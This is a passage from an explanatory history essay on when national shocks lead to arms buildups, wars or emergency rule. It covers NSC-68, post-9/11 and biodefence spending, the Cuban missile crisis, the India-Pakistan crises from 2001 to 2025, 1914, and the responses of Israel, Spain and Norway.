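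During the pandemic, South Africa's government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law instead of using that clause. The law let a minister extend the measures a month at a time without a vote in parliament. The state of disaster lasted just over two years.

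## When has a shock set off an arms buildup?

An arms buildup is harder to undo than an emergency power, which a government can let lapse. By the time the fear has passed, a rival may have built weapons in response. The clearest American example of a shock setting off a buildup is the North Korean invasion of South Korea in June 1950, after which President Harry Truman adopted a rearmament plan he had thought too expensive. But fear does not always lead to more weapons. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and within a year they had signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test.

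### How one country's defence becomes another's threat

Military planners usually have more projects than money. A president who wants to hold down taxes can refuse most of them in quiet times, but after a shock a refusal looks reckless. Money tends to go first to plans that officials have already written, which fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. Those plans may therefore have little to do with the event that frightened people.

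A rival that sees the new bombers or divisions cannot be sure they are only for defence, so it builds more of its own. If two countries have 100 missiles each and both add 50, they have paid for 100 more missiles between them and neither has gained an advantage. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis later argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive weapons look like offensive ones.

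Some rivals are aggressive, however, and a buildup may prevent a war with them that restraint would encourage. Governments have to choose before they know which kind of rival they face, and after a shock they are likely to assume it is aggressive.

### NSC-68, a plan without a price

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Mao Zedong's Communists took power in China that October. In January 1950 Truman ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the review and delivered it in April as a secret paper known as NSC-68.

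In the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, Nitze's team warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack. They called for a "rapid and sustained build-up" of political, economic and military strength but did not say what it would cost. Nitze later admitted that he had in mind about $50 billion a year and that other officials would never have agreed to a paper containing that figure, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

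Truman had planned to spend about $13 billion on defence in the next fiscal year. His defence secretary, Louis Johnson, had promised to keep costs down and stormed out of a meeting about the draft of NSC-68. Truman neither approved nor rejected the finished paper but asked for a study of its cost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* suggests that the paper might have mattered little without the Korean War.

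Nitze's team acknowledged the risk of a security dilemma. Their conclusions repeated a 1948 warning that war could arise through "Soviet misinterpretation of our intentions" or because Americans misjudged how Moscow would react to US measures. Nitze also consulted outsiders with similar worries, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, but they did not change his mind. He believed that American weakness had provoked Japan to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941, and that the Soviets had begun taking risks when the United States demobilised after the war.

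### What the Korean War paid for

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. Truman sent American troops and asked Congress for another $10 billion for the armed forces and $4 billion in military aid, most of it for allies in Europe. He approved NSC-68 on 30 September, after the extra funding had begun.

A second shock followed when a massive Chinese offensive drove American and allied forces back from North Korea's northern border. On 2 December the CIA warned that the Soviet Union might be trying to provoke a general war between the United States and China. A week later Truman wrote in his diary, "It looks like World War III is here," according to the Wilson Center's *Korea and the Fear of World War III*. He requested another $16.8 billion that month and declared a national emergency. Officials moved the deadline for completing the buildup from mid-1954 to mid-1952.

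The figures below come from the Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2025* (2024). The budget column shows the money that Congress let the department commit each year, adjusted for inflation. The next column shows spending on national defence, which lags behind the budget and includes nuclear weapons work outside the department. Fiscal year 1950 is a good baseline because it ended five days after the invasion.

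| Fiscal year | Budget (billions of 2025 dollars) | Defence spending as share of GDP | Active-duty troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 262 | 4.9% | 1.46 million |
| 1951 | 665 | 7.2% | 3.25 million |
| 1952 | 870 | 12.9% | 3.64 million |
| 1953 | 725 | 13.8% | 3.56 million |
| 1955 | 496 | 10.5% | 2.94 million |
| 1960 | 526 | 9.0% | 2.48 million |

The American defence budget more than tripled in two years, and much of the increase was not spent on the war in Korea. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* estimates that the war cost 4.2 percent of GDP in 1952, while all defence spending came to 13.2 percent. Defence had taken about 5 percent before the war, so the fighting accounts for only about half of the increase in defence's share of GDP. The rest paid for forces elsewhere, including four more divisions in Europe, and for long-range bombers and nuclear weapons.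 The American nuclear stockpile grew from about 300 weapons in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

The budget fell after the armistice of 1953, but even at its lowest point since then, in 1955, it was about 90 percent above the 1950 figure. The buildup lasted for decades in dollars and forces, but it did not permanently increase the burden on the economy. By 2000 defence took only 2.9 percent of a much larger GDP, less than before the Korean War.

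Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, said that "Korea saved us". Historians still dispute whether he and Nitze had judged the Soviet threat correctly. Soviet archives show that Stalin approved the North Korean invasion beforehand, so the Americans were right that Moscow had become bolder, but historians have found no plan in them for the world war that Washington feared.

The Soviet side armed too. In January 1951 Stalin told Eastern European leaders to expand their armies quickly. Soviet forces grew from about 2.9 million in 1948 to 5.8 million in 1955, according to figures later given by his successor, Nikita Khrushchev. This growth is consistent with the security dilemma but does not prove it, because Soviet forces had probably begun growing before the American buildup. Stalin also saw the American difficulties in Korea as a chance to arm as well as a danger, according to a Romanian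 delegate's notes.

### Military spending after 9/11

After 9/11, Congress paid for the wars largely through emergency funds separate from the Pentagon's ordinary, or base, budget, so the two can be compared. The table gives the Department of Defense's figures in 2025 dollars, converted using the department's overall inflation adjustment for each year. It leaves out other emergency spending, such as hurricane relief.

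| Fiscal year | Base budget (billions of 2025 dollars) | War funds (billions of 2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | About 527 | About 42 |
| 2008 | About 708 | About 276 |
| 2010 | About 752 | About 231 |
| 2015 | About 656 | About 83 |

Fiscal year 2001 ended on 30 September, so Congress provided its war funds just after the attacks. Spending in 2008 was about $458 billion higher than the 2001 base budget, and growth in the base budget accounted for roughly two-fifths of the increase.

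The US armed forces hardly grew after the September 11 attacks, unlike in 1950, with active-duty troops rising from 1.45 million in 2001 to 1.51 million in 2010. But spending on weapons research rose by more than 60 percent after inflation between 2001 and 2008, and only about 2 percent of the 2008 research spending came from war funds. Much of the research money went to projects that predated the attacks and were of little use against al-Qaeda, such as missile defence and the F-35 fighter.

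It is hard to say how much of this growth the attacks caused, because the budget had already begun to rise in 1999 and Bush had promised missile defences before 9/11. The division between the base and war budgets is also unreliable. The Congressional Research Service notes that the post-9/11 figures seem to be based on a broader definition of war costs than those for Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War. After Congress capped the base budget in 2011, the Pentagon moved some ordinary expenses into the war funds, which the caps did not cover. The 2015 figures therefore probably understate how much of the base increase survived.

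Even so, as a share of GDP, the increase was less lasting than the one after Korea. In 2015 the base budget was 2.7 percent of GDP, slightly less than the department's total budget in 2001.

Al-Qaeda could not build weapons to match those of the United States, but other countries could respond to American weapons with their own. In December 2001 Bush announced that the United States would leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. President Vladimir Putin presented new Russian nuclear weapons in 2018 and described them as a response to that decision. He had other reasons to want them, but a defence that might stop Russian missiles was bound to worry Russia's leaders, whatever the United States intended.

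### Anthrax and the biodefence boom

The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. Besides strengthening the case for invading Iraq, they set off an expansion of biodefence, the effort to detect and treat diseases that an attacker might spread. Federal civilian spending on biodefence rose from less than $1 billion in 2001 to about $5 billion a year by mid-decade. At the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, the biodefence budget grew from about $50 million in 2001 to around $1.5 billion in 2003.

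Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for diseases that almost nobody catches. Project BioShield, which Congress approved in 2004, was meant to solve this by letting the government promise to buy drugs and vaccines that were still in development. Its $5.6 billion was meant to last ten years. The law also let regulators authorise unapproved products in an emergency.

The first large contract was for a small company called VaxGen to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877 million, but VaxGen missed its deadlines and the government cancelled the deal in 2006. Other investments helped in natural outbreaks. BioShield money supported a safer smallpox vaccine that doctors used against mpox in 2022, and regulators used the emergency procedure to release the first COVID-19 vaccines in the United States.

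The research needed secure laboratories. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the number of American laboratories at the highest safety level grew from five before the attacks to 15 by 2007, including some not yet operating. The number of laboratories one level down that were registered to handle the most dangerous pathogens rose from about 400 in 2004 to about 1,500 in 2010. The GAO warned that no single agency was responsible for judging how many laboratories the country needed or what combined risk they posed.

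Accidents showed that the risks were real. In 2014 dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax that colleagues thought they had killed. The following year, the Pentagon discovered that an army site in Utah had been sending out live anthrax by mistake for about a decade. Nobody fell ill in either case. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists had also signed an open letter arguing that biodefence was drawing money away from research on diseases that harmed far more people.

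A deliberate attack by an insider was a more serious worry. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI named as the sender of the letters, studied anthrax at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Genetic tests linked the spores to a flask in his care, and he had worked alone at night shortly before both mailings. The Justice Department suggested that his vaccine work was in trouble and that he hoped an attack would revive interest in it. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

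There are good reasons for doubt. The FBI had spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and compensated. More than a hundred people had access to spores from Ivins's flask. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, and in 2014 the GAO criticised the FBI's statistical methods. But both reviews examined only the science, and an independent panel of psychiatrists and other experts found the circumstantial evidence persuasive.

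If the FBI was right that the attack came from inside the US biodefence programme, the United States responded by giving many more people the kind of access the attacker had. By 2008 nearly 15,000 people had permission to handle the most dangerous pathogens, according to a congressional commission on weapons of mass destruction. Congress and the agencies tightened security and background checks, but such checks can't reliably identify a trusted employee who later decides to attack.

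Biodefence also creates a security dilemma, because scientists may have to grow a dangerous pathogen to test a vaccine against it, and an outsider can't easily tell why they are growing it. Russia exploited this ambiguity in 2022 when it accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukraine. The United Nations said it knew of no such programme.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. After 13 days, Khrushchev agreed in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Enemy fire killed one American, a pilot whom Soviet forces shot down over Cuba.

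During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Neither idea was new. American diplomats had proposed a direct link before the crisis, and test ban negotiations had begun in 1958, as people grew alarmed about radioactive fallout. So a shock can also create an opportunity for arms control that was already under discussion.

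The treaty restrained the arms race less than its supporters had hoped. It let both sides keep testing underground, and American military leaders made a vigorous underground programme a condition of their support. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

The American defence budget fell by about 7 percent, after adjusting for inflation, between fiscal years 1963 and 1965, before the Vietnam War drove it up again. But the United States had already built up its forces in fiscal year 1962, when the budget grew by nearly 14 percent as Kennedy expanded the missile force and responded to a crisis over Berlin.

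The Soviet Union drew a different lesson from having to back down. Its deputy foreign minister Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that his country would never let this happen again. The Soviets had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 and about 1,500 a decade later, more than the United States had. Some of these missile programmes began before the crisis, so the crisis probably strengthened an existing Soviet determination to catch up.

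### What decides between restraint and buildup?

Officials also had proposals for restraint in 1950, so having a plan ready doesn't fully explain why they chose a buildup. That January, George Kennan, Nitze's predecessor, urged another attempt at international control of nuclear weapons before the United States built a hydrogen bomb. He lost the argument before the Korean War began.

Leaders' beliefs about what had caused the danger seem to have mattered more. Truman's advisers believed that the Communists had attacked in Korea because the West looked weak, so the obvious remedy was to become stronger. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both seen how easily they could lose control. On the most dangerous day of the crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down the American plane without Moscow's permission, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace by accident. Better communication might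 have solved that problem in a way that more missiles would not.

The balance of forces also affected what each side could give up. Kennedy had a large lead in nuclear weapons and had come out of the crisis looking like the winner, so restraint did him little political harm at home. Khrushchev wanted the test ban too, but Soviet military leaders did not want to remain so far behind.

Agreements also depend on whether each side can catch the other cheating. American and Soviet instruments could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but they could not reliably distinguish small underground tests from earthquakes. The Soviets would not accept as many inspections as Washington wanted, so the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests. Biological research is even harder to monitor. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty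 banning biological weapons, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American secrets. The administration did not change its mind after the anthrax letters arrived two months later.

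## How often do shocks escalate, and why do similar attacks end differently?

The Cuban missile crisis ended with a hotline and a test ban, but one famous case of restraint can't show whether restraint is common. To find out, we need a count that includes the shocks after which little happened.

### What a list of famous cases hides

Historians write mostly about shocks that escalated, so famous cases make escalation look more common than it is and can also mislead people about its causes.

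In a hypothetical set of 200 deadly attacks, 10 lead to war or emergency rule, and officials had a war plan ready in 8 of those 10. How strongly this suggests that ready plans are dangerous depends on how often officials had one in the other 190 cases.

| | Escalated | Did not escalate | Chance of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan ready | 8 | 76 | 9.5% |
| No plan ready | 2 | 114 | 1.7% |

With these numbers, a ready plan makes escalation more than five times as likely, but more than nine in ten attacks don't escalate. If officials had also had plans in 152 of the 190 cases that didn't escalate, the chance of escalation would be 5 percent with or without a plan, so plans wouldn't help explain why some attacks escalate and others don't.

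### A count of attacks that killed at least 100 people

START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, maintains the Global Terrorism Database, the largest public record of such attacks. START's *Mass-Fatality, Coordinated Attacks Worldwide, and Terrorism in France* (2015) counts 176 occasions between 1970 and 2014 when terrorists killed more than 100 people in one country on one day, excluding the attackers. The first was in August 1978, when arsonists burned down the Cinema Rex in Abadan, Iran. There were about four a year from then until 2013, and 26 in 2014, according to Homeland Security Today's *Mass-Fatality Coordinated Attacks Worldwide and Terrorism in France*. Iraq and Nigeria had nine each that year, and few people outside those countries could name any of them.

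These totals do not include what governments did next. Ben-Yehuda and Levin-Banchik (2010), in *The dangers of terror in World Politics*, identified only 26 international crises that terrorist acts set off between 1918 and 2006. Because they started from crises rather than attacks, their figure can't give the share of attacks that led to a crisis.

A rough estimate is possible using a list of attacks from Johnston, in *Map of worst terrorist attacks worldwide*, a private archive. The answer depends heavily on what counts, so these are the rules:

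- The period runs from August 1978 to February 2016, when Johnston last updated the list.
- An attack must have killed at least 100 people, not counting the attackers.
- Two hijackings and one airliner crash are left out because nobody established that the people responsible had a political aim beyond seeking asylum.
- Attacks by one side in a civil war or insurgency already under way in the same country are left out, because the government was already fighting. This removes every listed attack in Iraq, Nigeria, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Algeria and Colombia, among others, and most of those in Russia.
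- The responding government can be that of the country where the attack took place or of the country whose embassy, airline or citizens the attackers targeted.
- War means a new and sustained military campaign within 90 days. A single raid does not count.
- Emergency rule means a declared state of emergency or martial law within 90 days. Declarations that only release disaster relief do not count.
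- The timing is enough, even if the attack may not have caused the response.

Nineteen attacks remain.

| What followed within 90 days | Attacks |
|---|---|
| War | Moscow apartment bombing, 1999; 9/11, 2001 |
| Emergency rule without a new war | Cinema Rex, 1978; Paris, 2015 |
| Neither | Grand Mosque in Mecca, 1979; airliner bombings in 1983 (Gulf Air), 1985 (Air India), 1987 (Korean Air), 1988 (Pan Am) and 1989 (UTA); Bombay, 1993; Oklahoma City, 1995; US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, 1998; Bali, 2002; Madrid, 2004; Mumbai, 2006 and 2008; Garissa in Kenya, 2015; Ankara, 2015 |

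Four of the 19 shocks (21 percent) escalated. The 19 are not a random sample, and even if they were, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 9 to 43 percent.

Two of the four escalations are doubtful. Iran's shah imposed martial law in September 1978 because of mass protests, which the cinema fire had intensified but not started. Russian troops had already been fighting Chechen-led militants in Dagestan for a month when the Moscow bomb went off. Without these two attacks, the rate falls to 2 in 17, or 12 percent. If single raids count as escalation, the rate rises to 6 in 19, or 32 percent, because President Bill Clinton fired missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan after the embassy bombings and Kenya bombed militant camps in Somalia after the Garissa massacre.

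Leaving out civil wars also excludes some attacks that did not lead to escalation and some that did. The United States pulled its marines out of Lebanon within months of the 1983 bombing of the American and French barracks in Beirut. In Pakistan, President Pervez Musharraf declared a state of emergency 16 days after a bombing in Karachi in October 2007, but he used it mainly to get rid of hostile judges.

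Johnston's list is incomplete too. It has 58 attacks for 2000 to 2014, whereas START counts 83 days with more than 100 deaths. Most of the missing attacks probably took place in civil wars, which the rules exclude anyway. A better study could match the Global Terrorism Database with *EmPower Data* (Stewart 2024), which records emergency declarations around the world from 1995 to 2022.

The best guess is therefore that about one in five very deadly attacks on a country at peace leads to war or emergency rule. That is far lower than the famous cases suggest, but still high enough to worry about. This estimate is a poor guide to shocks that kill few people, like the Reichstag fire. Such shocks are far more common, so the chance that any one of them escalates must be much smaller.

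### Does the public push leaders into it?

Leaders may escalate partly because frightened voters demand it, or at least reward it. The political scientist John Mueller (1970) was the first to study this systematically, in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson*. He used regression analysis on some 300 Gallup polls of presidential approval, taken between 1945 and January 1969, to separate the effects of time in office, international events, economic slumps and war. In a 1973 book he defined the events that produce a rally in approval as international, directly involving the United States and its president, and "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused".

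Mueller found that presidents gained about as much support from bad events as from good ones. John F. Kennedy's approval peaked after the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, though Mueller thought this was partly because Kennedy had just taken office. A leader can therefore gain support after a disaster that his own government failed to prevent.

The rally in presidential approval after 9/11 was the largest on record. According to Hetherington and Nelson (2003), in *Anatomy of a Rally Effect*, George W. Bush's approval rose from 51 percent on 10 September to 86 percent five days later and 90 percent on 22 September. The previous record was an 18-point jump at the start of the 1991 Gulf War, and Franklin Roosevelt's approval rose 12 points after Pearl Harbor. Most of Bush's new supporters came from outside his party. Among Democrats, his approval rose from 28 to 84 percent.

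Bush's approval boost also lasted unusually long. Gallup (2002) reported that earlier presidents typically began to slip from their peak within one to four weeks, but Bush stayed within five points of his for 16 weeks. He then lost about six points every three months. A pollster quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Falls to Pre-9/11 Approval Rating* found that every earlier boost had vanished within 46 weeks, whereas Bush's lasted just over two years. Roughly two-thirds of Americans still approved of him when Congress voted on Iraq in October 2002.

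Other opinions returned to normal much sooner. The share of Americans who said they trusted the government most or all of the time rose from 30 percent in March 2001 to 64 percent after the attacks, but by July 2002 it had fallen nearly to its earlier level. In January 2002, 69 percent trusted the government on national security and terrorism, but only 38 percent trusted it on matters such as health care and the economy. Bush thus kept the public's trust longest on the issues where he wanted freedom to act.

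Scholars disagree about why rallies happen. One group thinks people support the president as a symbol of the nation. The political scientist Richard Brody argued that rallies occur when opposition politicians keep quiet and voters therefore hear no criticism. Hetherington and Nelson think patriotism starts a rally and the opposition's silence prolongs it. They point out that politicians often keep quiet because they see that the public has already rallied. When John Connally, a Republican presidential candidate, criticised Jimmy Carter the day after Iranians seized American hostages in 1979, the reaction was so hostile that Connally reversed himself.

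But 9/11 is a poor guide to other attacks. In *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes*, Godefroidt combined 326 studies with more than 400,000 respondents in total. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, terrorism had a correlation of 0.126 with hostility to outsiders, 0.131 with conservative views and 0.090 with rallying to the nation and its leaders. These effects are small. A correlation of 0.090 accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation between people. In Godefroidt's illustration, terrorism would move someone neutral about the Republican Party by about 7 points on a 100-point scale.

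The average rally correlation was 0.224 in studies of 9/11 and 0.061 in other studies. In Israel, which has had far more experience of terrorism, it was practically zero. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024) reached a similar conclusion about Europe in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust*. Much of the evidence for rallies there had come from unusual cases, such as the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*.

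This evidence has gaps. Only seven of Godefroidt's 326 studies took place outside the West and Israel, only 2 percent of the estimates concerned far-right terrorism, and few studies followed people over time. She also found signs that researchers were more likely to publish studies showing a rally, which would make even the small average too high.

Voters therefore seldom force a government to escalate, though they may allow it to. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments are less likely to declare emergencies in election years, presumably because they think emergencies are unpopular.

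### Four attacks on India

India and Pakistan offer a better comparison than most because the circumstances stayed much the same for a quarter of a century. Both countries have had nuclear weapons and a territorial dispute over Kashmir throughout, and India blamed each of the attacks below on militants based in Pakistan.

| Attack | Deaths, excluding attackers | India's response |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament in New Delhi, December 2001 | 9 | Mobilised about 500,000 troops for ten months |
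| Mumbai, November 2008 | 166 | Diplomatic pressure, no military action |
| Pulwama in Kashmir, February 2019 | 40 | Air strike inside Pakistan |
| Pahalgam in Kashmir, April 2025 | 26 | Strikes on Pakistan, then four days of fighting |

The deadliest attack brought the mildest response, so the death toll explains very little here.

In December 2001 Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee aimed to frighten Pakistan into handing over 20 wanted men and stopping militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir. But the army's main attacking forces were at peacetime bases far from the border and needed about three weeks to deploy. The army chief, General Sundararajan Padmanabhan, later said he had been unable to send large forces across quickly. By mid-January, Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had publicly promised to act against the militants, and American diplomats were urging India to wait.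 War came close again in May 2002, after gunmen killed more than 30 people, many of them soldiers' relatives, at an army camp in Kashmir. Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, then got Musharraf to promise to end the infiltration permanently. India began to withdraw its troops in October. By then hundreds of its soldiers had died in accidents, many while handling mines. Despite Musharraf's promise, the infiltration resumed.

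After the Mumbai attack, India had stronger evidence than before, because police had captured one of the ten gunmen alive. Shivshankar Menon, then India's top diplomat, wrote in his 2016 book *Choices* that he first pressed for immediate and visible retaliation. He came to think the government had been right to refuse, because an attack would have united Pakistanis behind their army and weakened Pakistan's new civilian government. Other countries would also have treated it as another quarrel between India and Pakistan instead of helping India against the militants. He also doubted that bombing a few camps would do much damage. Palaniappan Chidambaram, who became home minister days after the attack, said in 2025 that he too had considered retribution, but that foreign governments were urging India not to start a war and the foreign ministry's advice against retaliating had prevailed.

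These politicians and officials were defending an unpopular decision years later, but their accounts agree on the main point, that they expected to gain more from restraint. Menon also predicted that no Indian government could make the same choice again.

Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, chose differently. In 2016, after militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri, Indian commandos raided the Pakistani side of Kashmir. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 paramilitary police, and Indian jets bombed what the government said was a militant training camp near Balakot. India had not bombed Pakistan proper since the war of 1971. The foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, called the strike a "non-military" and pre-emptive action against militants planning more attacks. Satellite images suggested the bombs had done little damage. Pakistan bombed open ground on the Indian side the next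 day, shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot, whom it released within three days. Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, later claimed that each side had feared the other was preparing nuclear weapons, and that American officials had talked them out of it.

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians, most of them Hindu tourists, near Pahalgam. Pakistan denied involvement and offered to cooperate with a neutral investigation, but India did not take up the offer. On 7 May India struck nine sites, including some in Punjab, Pakistan's most important province. It described the strikes as measured and not meant to escalate. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft. Over the next three days, the two sides attacked each other with drones and missiles, and India hit Pakistani air bases. Dozens of people died. President Trump announced a ceasefire on 10 May and took credit for it, but India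 insists the two armies arranged it directly.

Several changes made the later responses larger. After the slow mobilisation of 2001, the Indian army developed plans for quick, limited attacks, and later governments bought missiles and drones that could hit a building deep inside Pakistan without sending in an army. Each strike that did not lead to nuclear war made the next one look safer, and voters came to expect at least as strong a response the next time. Modi had campaigned on being tougher than his predecessors. After the fighting in 2025, he said that India would answer every terrorist attack and would make no distinction between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them, which is close to what Bush said on the evening of 9/11.

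The party in power cannot fully explain India's responses, since Vajpayee and Modi belonged to the same party and Vajpayee never attacked Pakistan. The responses were not bound to escalate either. After a car bomb killed more than a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, India called the attack terrorism but did not strike Pakistan in the weeks that followed.

### Why war came in 1914 and not in 1912 or 1913

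The murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914 was a shock but not a mass-casualty event. Five weeks later, most of Europe's great powers were at war. Yet the same powers had faced several Balkan crises in the previous two years without fighting each other.

In the autumn of 1912, Serbia and its allies drove the Ottoman Empire out of most of the Balkans, and Serbian troops reached the Adriatic Sea. Austria-Hungary was determined to keep Serbia away from the coast. Russia supported Serbia, and both powers reinforced their troops near their shared border. Ambassadors met in London under the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, and agreed to create an independent Albania, which denied Serbia a port. Germany, Austria-Hungary's only strong ally, urged restraint. In March 1913 Russia and Austria-Hungary agreed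 to reduce their forces.

In the next crisis, in October 1913, the Austrian government gave Serbia eight days to withdraw from Albanian territory, without calling a conference, and Serbia obeyed. The government drew a different lesson this time, that an ultimatum was quicker than diplomacy and seemed to carry little risk.

Austria-Hungary had an enemy and a plan long before the murder at Sarajevo. Its chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, is said to have proposed war against Serbia 25 times in 1913 alone. Four days before the murder, Franz von Matscheko, a foreign ministry official, finished a memorandum on isolating Serbia diplomatically. After the murder, his superiors gave the memorandum a more warlike conclusion and sent it to Berlin.

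Germany's answer was the biggest change. On 5 and 6 July, Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor promised to support Austria-Hungary whatever it did, and pressed it to act soon. When Grey proposed another conference later that month, Germany rejected it. The assassination had also removed Vienna's most powerful opponent of a war with Serbia, Franz Ferdinand. The Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, opposed war for about two weeks and then gave in.

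The evidence against Serbia's government was weaker than the ultimatum implied. Friedrich von Wiesner, an official Vienna sent to Sarajevo, reported on 13 July that Serbian officials had helped the assassins but that nothing showed the government had known. Ten days later, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept demands that included letting Austrian officials take part in the investigation on Serbian soil. Serbia accepted most of them. Austria-Hungary declared war anyway, Russia mobilised in support of Serbia, and the alliances brought in Germany, France and Britain.

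Historians still argue about who was most responsible for the war. Fritz Fischer claimed in 1961 that Germany had wanted a war for its own purposes, while Christopher Clark spread the blame more widely in his 2012 book *The Sleepwalkers*. If Fischer was right, the murder was more like the reported attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, which gave leaders an occasion to do something they already wanted. Either way, Germany restrained Austria-Hungary in the winter of 1912 but not in July 1914.

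### Israel, Spain and Norway

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that ruled the Gaza Strip, and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. Israel began bombing Gaza within hours and declared war the next day. It called up more than 300,000 reservists and invaded on 27 October. Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948, so it did not need to declare one. By the end of November 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 Palestinian deaths among both fighters and civilians.

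Israelis overwhelmingly supported the war that followed Hamas's attack, but they did not rally behind Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. In a poll that the newspaper *Maariv* published two weeks after the attack, 80 percent of Israelis said he should publicly accept responsibility for the failure to prevent it, so a rise in his popularity does not explain why he escalated. One opposition party still joined an emergency government to help run the war. Hardly anybody in Israeli politics argued for waiting, because Hamas was next door and held hostages, and its leaders promised more attacks.

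American pressure affected the scope of the war more than the decision to fight it. On 11 October, Defence Minister Yoav Gallant pressed for a pre-emptive attack on Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia allied with Hamas. President Biden urged Netanyahu against it, and the cabinet held back. A week later Biden publicly warned Israelis not to let anger lead them into mistakes like those Americans had made after 9/11. But Israel went on to invade Lebanon in the autumn of 2024 and attack Iran in June 2025.

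Spain had many more deaths than India in 2019 or 2025 but did not respond in a comparable way. On 11 March 2004, bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed 191 people, three days before a general election. José María Aznar's government immediately blamed ETA, the Basque separatist group, and the United Nations Security Council condemned ETA by name the same day. But police soon found a van with detonators and a recording of verses from the Koran, and before the vote they arrested the first suspects, who had no link to ETA. Many Spaniards concluded that the government was hiding the truth to keep the public from connecting an Islamist attack with Spain's unpopular part in the Iraq war. Aznar's party lost. The new prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, brought the troops home from Iraq, as he had promised before the bombings. Courts tried the surviving suspects and convicted most of them.

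Spain's constitution provides for three levels of emergency, and the government used none of them. The early false accusation did less harm than the ones in 1933 and 1964 because independent police work and an election followed within 72 hours. If the election had been a year away, Aznar might have had longer to defend his version, though the evidence against it was already strong.

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik, a far-right extremist, set off a bomb in Oslo and then shot young people at a Labour Party island summer camp. He killed 77 people, which is below the threshold of 100 deaths. Norway's prime minister, Jens Stoltenberg, promised to respond with more democracy and openness. A court sentenced Breivik to 21 years in preventive detention, which judges can extend, and an independent commission sharply criticised the police for reaching the island too slowly. Labour's support rose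 steeply in the polls, so Norway had a rally without escalation. Researchers have hardly studied far-right attacks, so it is difficult to know how Norwegians would have reacted to a foreign Islamist.

### Which differences mattered?

All the wars in these comparisons were fought against an enemy that could be identified and located. Spain and Norway had nobody to invade, since the Madrid bombers mostly lived in Spain and Breivik was a Norwegian acting alone. But having an identifiable enemy does not always lead to war. After the Korean Air bombing in 1987, one of the two North Korean agents responsible survived a suicide attempt and confessed. South Korea, which was about to host the Olympics and had millions of people within range of North Korean guns, did not retaliate. Emergency rule does not require a foreign enemy, because a government can use it against suspects at home, as France did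 in 2015.

Strong evidence against the enemy made surprisingly little difference to whether states escalated. India had its best evidence in 2008, after the Mumbai attacks, but held back. Austria-Hungary went to war in 1914 even though its own investigator, Friedrich von Wiesner, had reported no proof that Serbia's government was involved in the assassination of Franz Ferdinand.

A prepared plan seems to matter less than the famous cases suggest. Conrad had wanted to attack Serbia throughout the crises of 1912 and 1913, so his plans cannot explain why war came in 1914 rather than earlier. Israel had spent years trying to contain Hamas and had no settled plan to destroy it, yet it invaded Gaza in less than three weeks. The available military options matter more, at least in India's case. In 2001 the government had few options between full-scale war and no attack, and it did not attack. By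 2019 it could order a small strike, which made acting easier but also led to exchanges of fire that neither India nor Pakistan fully controlled.

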